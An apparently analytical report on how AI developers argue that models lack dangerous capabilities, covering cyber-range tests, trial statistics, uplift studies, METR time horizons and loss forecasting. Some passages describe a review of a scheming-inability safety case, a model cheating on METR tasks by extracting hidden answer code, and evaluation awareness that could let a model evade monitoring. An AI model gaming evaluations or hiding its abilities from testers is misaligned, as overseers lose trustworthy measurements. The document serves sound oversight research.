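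Even thorough testers may lack resources that an attacker has. For example, a state might train a model on a private collection of software flaws and get much better results than the developer did. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a conservative pass mark to allow for this.

### The pass mark and its margin

In the cyber example, the developer would compare the model's scores with those of people at different levels of skill. The claim fails if the model raises the non-expert to the apprentice's level. A safety margin means requiring the model to stay well below that point, so that the conclusion still holds despite some mistakes in the testing and some improvements after release. The scientists who met in Venice placed early-warning thresholds below the red lines for a similar reason.

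Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring the margin by testing the model on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it. If a model can do only the simplest version, the developer can cite the gap between that version and a real attack. They give GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its margin is so large that few people would ask for test results.

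Safety margins at the frontier do not last long. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If a developer's best model could handle tasks a quarter as long as those that would make it dangerous, a successor on that trend would close the gap in a little over nine months. Two models from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, improved faster than the trend, so the gap could close even sooner.

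### The conclusion and its conditions

The finished argument covers one version of a model, released in a particular way, for a limited period. Clymer and colleagues call this period the deployment window and compare its end to the renewal of a safety certificate in other industries. The conclusion holds during the window only if:

- the model does not gain the ability by learning from its users
- nobody steals the weights or trains the model for the dangerous task
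- new scaffolding does not improve its performance by more than the margin
- the testers were nearly as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

A developer can keep checking these conditions while it controls the model, but not after it publishes the weights. It would then need a margin large enough to cover anything anyone might later do with the model.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggest that future work give each a probability. This would show how small doubts add up. If a case depends on five independent premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77 per cent. A developer could therefore meet a 95 per cent standard on every premise but not for the case as a whole.

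Outside reviewers have found this kind of case difficult to defend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. Two reviewers each looked for ways one branch of the argument could fail, then criticised each other's work. The team found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, missing justifications and objections that DeepMind had not resolved. If the burden of proof is on the developer, these faults are enough to reject the case, even though they do not show that the model could scheme.

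A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), extended the DeepMind argument with oversight and other safeguards. It found that many of the remaining objections "would be fatal for an inability argument alone". One objection that it rated as serious and left open was that tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed system an ability to act stealthily that the tested model lacked. According to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the inability claim and relying on the safeguards.

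Clymer and colleagues rated tests for dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but weak evidence for very powerful systems. An AI system that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise expects future systems to be too capable for developers to argue that they lack dangerous abilities, so developers will have to argue from safeguards or the model's reliability instead. Inability arguments therefore work only temporarily, and a treaty that accepted no other kind would become a ban once models passed the threshold for dangerous capabilities.

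### A simulated network attack

Cyberattack tests by the UK's AISI show how quickly a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can go out of date. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which a model has to take over completely in a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

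Suppose an agreement had barred the release of any model that could take over a small, undefended network by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of such an attack, leaving about half unfinished, and that no model before Mythos Preview had finished it. Anthropic, which had released Opus 4.6 in February, could therefore have argued from this test that the model lacked the barred capability, with the unfinished half as its margin.

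That rule-out would have needed several conditions. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the models' performance was still improving as the token budget grew. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a score still rising when a test stops is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The results would have supported only the claim that Opus 4.6 did not take over this undefended network within 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of such an attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, and an attacker might spend far more.

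The margin of 16 steps would also have been hard to interpret, because some steps are much harder than others. AISI warns that when a model stops making progress, the results do not show whether it lacked the necessary cyber skill or could not sustain a long plan. The difference matters because better scaffolding might fix poor planning without improving the model's cyber skill.

If the rule-out had been applied to frontier models in general, it would have held for about two months. In April, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. This did not prove that Opus 4.6 could do the same, so a rule-out for that model, with its conditions, could have stood. But a regulator who had assumed that the next model would be much like the last would have been wrong.

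The results also depended on the token budget. AISI reports that no model could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped at 10 million, Mythos Preview would have failed all ten attempts, and a developer could have presented the result as ruling out the capability, even though the model would have been just as capable.

Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents the systems that run industrial equipment. A developer might have used this failure to claim that the model could not attack such systems. AISI cautioned against that conclusion because the model got stuck on the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones. The test could not have shown the ability even if the model had it, so line 1 of the argument was false.

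The claim would have held for only about a month in any case. In May, AISI tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance may explain some of the increase from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones", but the earlier version had never finished "Cooling Tower". A rule-out therefore has to identify the exact version tested, and a developer that keeps training a model needs a new rule-out even if the model's name stays the same.

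| Model tested | Result on "The Last Ones" | What a developer could have ruled out | How long it would have stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, released February 2026 | Average of 16 of 32 steps, never finished | Takeover of this undefended network within 100 million tokens | About two months for the frontier as a whole; later results did not refute it for Opus 4.6 itself |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts, average of 22 steps | At most, takeover of "Cooling Tower" within the same budget | About a month, until the newer version |
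| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | Nothing on these two networks | None |

A different pass mark could have changed the verdict. If the limit had been success in at least half of the attempts, the April version would have passed and the May version would have failed. But that limit would make little sense for an attack that a criminal can repeat. If each attempt independently had a 30 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and would spend less than $1,000 at the price AISI gives for Opus 4.6. On real networks, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, so repeating the attack would be riskier than in the simulation.

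AISI said it could not be sure from its tests whether Mythos Preview could successfully attack well-defended companies, so a decision on release would have depended on who carried the burden of proof. AISI also concluded that its undefended test networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and it began work on harder ones. A test that nearly every model passes can no longer be used to rule out a dangerous capability. AISI's basic tasks had already become too easy, since every current frontier model had fully solved them since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

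A model that shows a dangerous capability in tests will not necessarily cause a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. An inability argument claims only that the harm requires the capability, and the harm may also require motive, money and poor defences. A developer that can no longer make this argument may still have other ways of proving safety.

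### When developers stopped ruling capabilities out

Frontier developers set their own capability thresholds and have had to decide whether their models reached them. Since 2025, some have repeatedly been unable to rule out that a model had reached a threshold, and have added safeguards without proof that it had.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models. Its policy required these protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It had clearly ruled out the ability in every earlier model, but announced that it could no longer do so because Opus 4 knew more about these fields.

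OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold.

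In February 2026, OpenAI extended this approach to cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first that it treated as High in that field, again as a precaution. OpenAI committed to the safeguards for a High model without finding that the model was one. In effect, it put the burden of proof on itself, since uncertain evidence led to the same safeguards as a positive result.

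The next level in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, which implied that they were below Critical.

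On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, a model still in development. It based this on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert opinion. Before it had established that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, the company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

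Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. The model scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

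OpenAI worries about leaked test answers. A model that has memorised them will score higher than its real ability warrants, so a developer could mistakenly classify a safe model as dangerous. A low score on a leaked test would therefore be even stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. Weak elicitation, where testers do too little to draw out a model's abilities, can make a dangerous model look safe, so a regulator reviewing an inability argument should worry most about how hard the testers tried.

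The finding also shows how proving that a model has an ability differs from proving that it lacks one. Experts could demonstrate that Astra broke into a protected system, and other experts could check whether the attack worked. If Astra had failed, OpenAI would still have had to argue that its experts were good enough, had enough time and had chosen suitable systems.

OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company no longer claimed that the model lacked the ability, but argued that it had reduced the risk enough by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and limiting who could access its most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

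Under these company policies, a developer that cannot rule out a capability must add safeguards and may face a delay. Under the Ditchley scientists' Chinese text, or any other rule requiring prior approval, the developer would have to wait until it had convinced a regulator. Developers may therefore be more willing to write "cannot rule out" now than they would be if those words kept a model off the market. A treaty that relied on developers' own reports would need to account for that change in incentives.

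In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic still ruled out a higher threshold, the ability to help create novel chemical and biological weapons. This is compatible with the company's caution about Opus 4, because designing a new weapon should take much more skill than following known methods for an existing one. But novelty also makes the claim harder to test. Evaluators can compare a model's instructions for a known pathogen with what specialists already know, but they have no such reference for a weapon that has never existed. They have to choose proxy tasks based on their best guess about which abilities its creators would need. If the guess is wrong, a model could fail every task and still be able to help create such a weapon.

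## What passed tests leave unproven

A model can pass every test its developer runs and still be dangerous. The testers may have run too few trials, studied too few people, set tasks that were too easy, or lacked the tools that would have let the model succeed. Each gap leaves something different unproven, and some are much easier to narrow than others.

### Too few trials

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent trials without seeing one. The chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If some value of *p* makes that chance smaller than 5 per cent, the testers can reject it with 95 per cent confidence, because they would very likely have seen a failure. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*)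 ≈ −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A developer that wanted to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 clean trials, and a billion uses of its model could still contain 100,000 failures. Most people who received these unsafe answers would probably do nothing with them, but the developer cannot control who receives them.

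Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower. Going from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence changes the 3 in the formula to 6.9, so testers need about 69,000 trials without a failure instead of 30,000. A failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials at any confidence level. A single failure raises the 95 per cent bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers who saw one in 30,000 trials could claim only a rate below about 1 in 6,300.

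When trials are expensive, testers run few of them and can set only a loose upper bound on the model's success rate. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated company network. If all ten had failed, the model could still have had a success rate of up to 26 per cent, and an attacker who made ten attempts at that rate would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same holds whenever testers and attackers make equal numbers of attempts, so testers need to make far more. With a hundred times as many attempts, all failures, they could put the attacker's chance below about 3 per cent. For an attacker who tries ten times, that means a thousand test attempts. At the $85 that AISI gives for an attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, these would cost $85,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Three million attempts would cost $255 million.

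Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers usually cannot demonstrate the reliability that the most critical software needs. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that their discussions began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support that figure. This would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software, or 340 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

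Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software goes into operation. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, its drafters accept that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

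A clean record is also weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. Suppose testers know nothing about the failure rate and so treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of *n* clean trials is 1/(*n* + 1) and the chance of 2*n* clean trials is 1/(2*n* + 1). After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is therefore (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. On this reasoning, if a trial release produced a million harmless conversations, there is only about an even chance that the next million will all be harmless. Greater confidence requires another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. Engineers can examine the design of an aircraft's control software, but nobody yet understands the inside of a frontier model well enough to do the same.

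### Forecasting failures that have not happened

Testers can learn more from a small test if they measure how close each query came to producing a dangerous answer. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a tester who sends it once will probably record a pass, but someone who sends it 1,000 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting an answer.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability for each query. They found that the highest value rose in a regular way as they drew more queries, so they could extend the pattern beyond the size of their test. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the dangerous answer once in 10⁸ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it will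 be 4.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000, or one attempt in 2,400. The testers could predict this without having seen a single dangerous answer.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to make forecasts for sets of up to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86 per cent. Some errors were large, and the average across all settings was a factor of about 50. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method gave too low a figure 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for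 a simpler statistical method.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger increases but did not test this, because generating billions of queries would have cost too much. People send deployed models billions of queries a day, so to stay within the tested range, a developer would need to test millions of queries to cover a single day's use.

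Jones and colleagues also assumed that people would ask the same kinds of question after release as during testing. Attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and customers find uses that the developer did not expect. Developers can partly correct for this by drawing test queries from a trial release and updating the forecast as new queries come in. For a stable population of users, that would give a regulator a rough failure rate and some warning before the rate became unacceptable, but it would be much less informative about a determined attacker.

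### A trial too small to tell

Trials with human volunteers resemble real misuse more closely than automated tests do, but they are usually small because they are slow and expensive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Working alone, they attempted a series of harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The judges did not know which group each participant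 was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6 per cent). A developer could not use this result to prove that AI gives novices no help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

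The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Given the actual rate in the group without AI, they calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result would occur 64 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95 per cent of the time if it made no difference. A regulator who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still put the probability of a doubling at about 40 per cent after a null result.

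Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The trial was most informative about growing human cells, the one laboratory task in the core series that most people could finish. On that task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. One borderline result among several tasks may be luck, and the researchers decided on the combined analysis only after low success rates had weakened the planned one. Still, the evidence leans towards AI helping somewhat.

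The same data would not be enough for a regulator to prove danger or for a developer to prove safety. If a law required the developer to show that AI made success no more than 1.5 times as likely, the interval would be far too wide. At most, the developer could claim that mid-2025 models probably did not make a novice more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating even that as a worst case. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and newer models and tools may help more.

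A larger trial would narrow the interval, but the size needed depends on the task. By standard formulas, a trial would need roughly 450 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing a task that 6.6 per cent complete unaided. To exclude an improvement of more than 1.5 times, if AI really made no difference, it would need about 1,500 in each group. If 55 per cent could complete the task unaided, about 85 in each group would be enough to exclude that improvement. Trials therefore yield more evidence per participant when they use tasks that about half of unaided people can finish, or when researchers record how far each person gets. But an easier task resembles the dangerous work less closely, so the developer gets a more precise result that is less relevant to that work.

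### Tests that run out of hard tasks

AISI's simulated networks and some other tests are now too easy for the strongest models. Testers can put an upper bound on a model's ability only if they have tasks that the model fails.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI ability. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR locates a model's ability between easier tasks that it can solve and harder ones that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR's estimate of 12 hours came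 with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR has more often had to guess how long those would take a person.

In June 2026, METR (2026) had even more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

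| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. If an agreement set an early-warning threshold at 100 hours, the model would be below it under the first rule and above it under the third, and under the second nobody could tell. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion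 may well be right, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which is what a regulator would want a rule-out to exclude.

Some of the errors make models look more capable than they are. In an earlier analysis of its own method, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertain task lengths might lower the strongest models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, though the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60. Excluding its public tasks, about 15 per cent of the suite, lowered the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent. For a regulator worried about missing a dangerous model, these errors matter less than the shortage of hard tasks.

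The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. It is therefore much easier for a developer to raise a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a treaty set every early-warning threshold at a tenth of the corresponding red line, some thresholds would give much less warning than others.

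METR has responded by adding harder tasks. It published the results in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

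Failures like these give testers an upper bound again, at least for the skills those tasks require, until a model succeeds at them. But harder tasks are expensive. To time three experts on a single 270-hour task, METR would have to pay for about 20 weeks of work. Open-ended answers also need human judges, who may disagree.

### Improvements after the test

Even when the tasks are hard enough, testers measure a model together with the tools they gave it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of software flaws of a common type. When another project gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer relying on the first result would have concluded that the model was nearly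 harmless at this task.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same gains as techniques such as tools, better prompts, scaffolding, and picking the best of several answers. Most of the techniques improved models as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The estimates came from published results on benchmarks that differed between techniques, so they show the rough size of the effect in 2023 and cannot predict the gain for a particular model.

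These gains also weaken limits on training compute. If a later technique improved performance on some dangerous task as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would, a model trained at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations would perform that task like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵.

More recent evidence shows that the gain depends on who uses the model. AISI's network tests showed that extra spending alone can reveal abilities, but in the 2025 biology trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A skilled attacker with money may get far more out of a model than its testers did, and a novice may get much less.

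Testers can partly close this gap by running the same test with increasing amounts of computing power, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and reporting how the score changes. If a tenfold increase in effort no longer raises the score, the developer has some reason to think that attackers with similar methods will not do much better. This conclusion would hold only for known methods and a limited time, so the developer would have to repeat the test when someone invented a better technique.

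### Whether tests can set an upper bound at all

Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at MIRI, think safety tests have fundamental limits as long as testers judge models only by their observed behaviour. They argue that when a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they do not know what it could do with different training or tools, because nobody has a principled way of telling whether testers have drawn out the model's best performance. A model might also pick up a missing skill from information in a conversation, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still manage the whole.

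Barnett and Thiergart were less pessimistic about misuse. To rule it out, testers need to find more of a model's abilities than an attacker could, but not all of them. Testers may have an advantage if they can use a version without safety training or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if someone steals the weights, so a developer that relies on it also has to show that its security is good enough. Barnett and Thiergart thought that testers could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states. They also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important threats or fail to draw out the models' full abilities.

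Misuse by people is easier to test for because human ability limits what an attacker can get a model to do. If the model itself is pursuing a harmful goal, it might use abilities that no human tester has found. Fine-tuning a model to reveal its abilities also gives less assurance in this case. Testers can train a model on known software flaws to see whether it can exploit them, but they have no examples of a kind of attack that humans have never discovered.

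Tests can set an upper bound on some models' abilities. GPT-2, for example, performs poorly enough to conclude that it cannot design a weapon. Better tools have improved models a great deal, but only up to a point. Suppose the best known techniques improve a model as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model that would need a thousandfold increase to become dangerous is then probably safe for now, while one that would need a threefold increase is not. Developers could state their safety margins as multiples of training compute, so that a regulator could compare them with the gains researchers have measured. The estimates would be rough, and they would not account for a new technique much better than any so far. The objection that tests cannot set upper bounds is much more convincing for frontier models, which are often close to a threshold.

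Developers also rely on tests for early warning. They look for precursors, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so closely that it appears before the next scheduled test, or both may appear at once because the same underlying improvement produced them. More frequent testing helps only with the first problem. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, models would improve about 2.4-fold between tests six months apart but only about 1.2-fold between monthly tests.

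### Dangers nobody tested for

Testers can fail to imagine attacks outside cybersecurity too. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts have missed. Passing any number of tests on known threats would not show whether a model had this ability. A developer can be honest about this gap by listing the threats it tested for and claiming nothing about others, and it can bring in outside specialists to lengthen the list. A regulator would then know what the evidence covered but would still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

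Running more trials also helps little if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but this behaviour could distort all of them at once. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR concluded that tests before release could never establish whether a model was merely getting better at evading a developer's monitoring, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

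## What can be shown before a model is trained

Evaluators can test only a model that exists, but several proposals demand proof earlier than that. Bengio called on developers to demonstrate the safety of their approach before training, and Miotti would make a company convince a regulator before it trained a model in his middle band. Buhl and colleagues also meant safety cases to cover development, which for them includes training. At that stage, a developer has four kinds of evidence to offer:

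- the plan for the run, including its training compute, data and design
- test results from smaller or earlier models
- forecasts that extend the trend in those results
- the safeguards around the run, such as security, monitoring and a way to stop it.

"Before training" can mean before pretraining or before the reinforcement learning that follows it. Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then use other methods, mainly reinforcement learning, to make it follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. There is no model to test before pretraining. The developer can test the base model before a reinforcement learning run, but the run may add abilities that the base model does not show.

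### Forecasting the loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To score it, researchers use held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and look at the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appeared. If these are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, these multiply to 0.01, so the loss is ln(100)/4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains that a model choosing among ten equally likely next tokens has a perplexity of 10. The model in the example was therefore about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.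 A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, as long as the model and its data grow too. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, which commonly have the form

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the compute and *E* is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself. A developer estimates *E*, *A* and *b* from small runs and then extends the curve. In this invented example the floor is 0.60, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above it:

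| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 10²⁶ (forecast) | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The three small runs together used about 11 per cent as much compute as the large one. Three results are just enough to estimate three unknowns, so the developer would need more runs to check that the curve fits. It could also file the forecast with a regulator before the large run, as the Ditchley scientists wanted developers to predict how their systems would behave. If the loss was then well below the forecast, the regulator would know that the developer had a stronger model than planned.

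### What the forecast leaves out

Even a developer that correctly forecasts a model's loss cannot tell from the forecast which abilities the model will have, because the loss is an average over all tokens and a dangerous ability may matter for very few of them. Suppose predicting one token in 10,000 requires working out how to exploit a software flaw, and a larger model raises the probability of those tokens from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The loss falls by ln(50)/10,000, or about 0.0004. A change that small would probably go unnoticed, though the model may have gone from useless to dangerous at that task.

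OpenAI has published figures that show how hard it is to read abilities from loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matched the scores of its models to what they could do:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of chain-of-thought, reasoning written out step by step |
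| Below 0.8 | "Transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 (not yet reached) | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki cannot name |

The essay does not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki stressed that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these scores. Matching abilities to scores may also exaggerate the role of pretraining. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that many things improve at once, so the fall in perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics.

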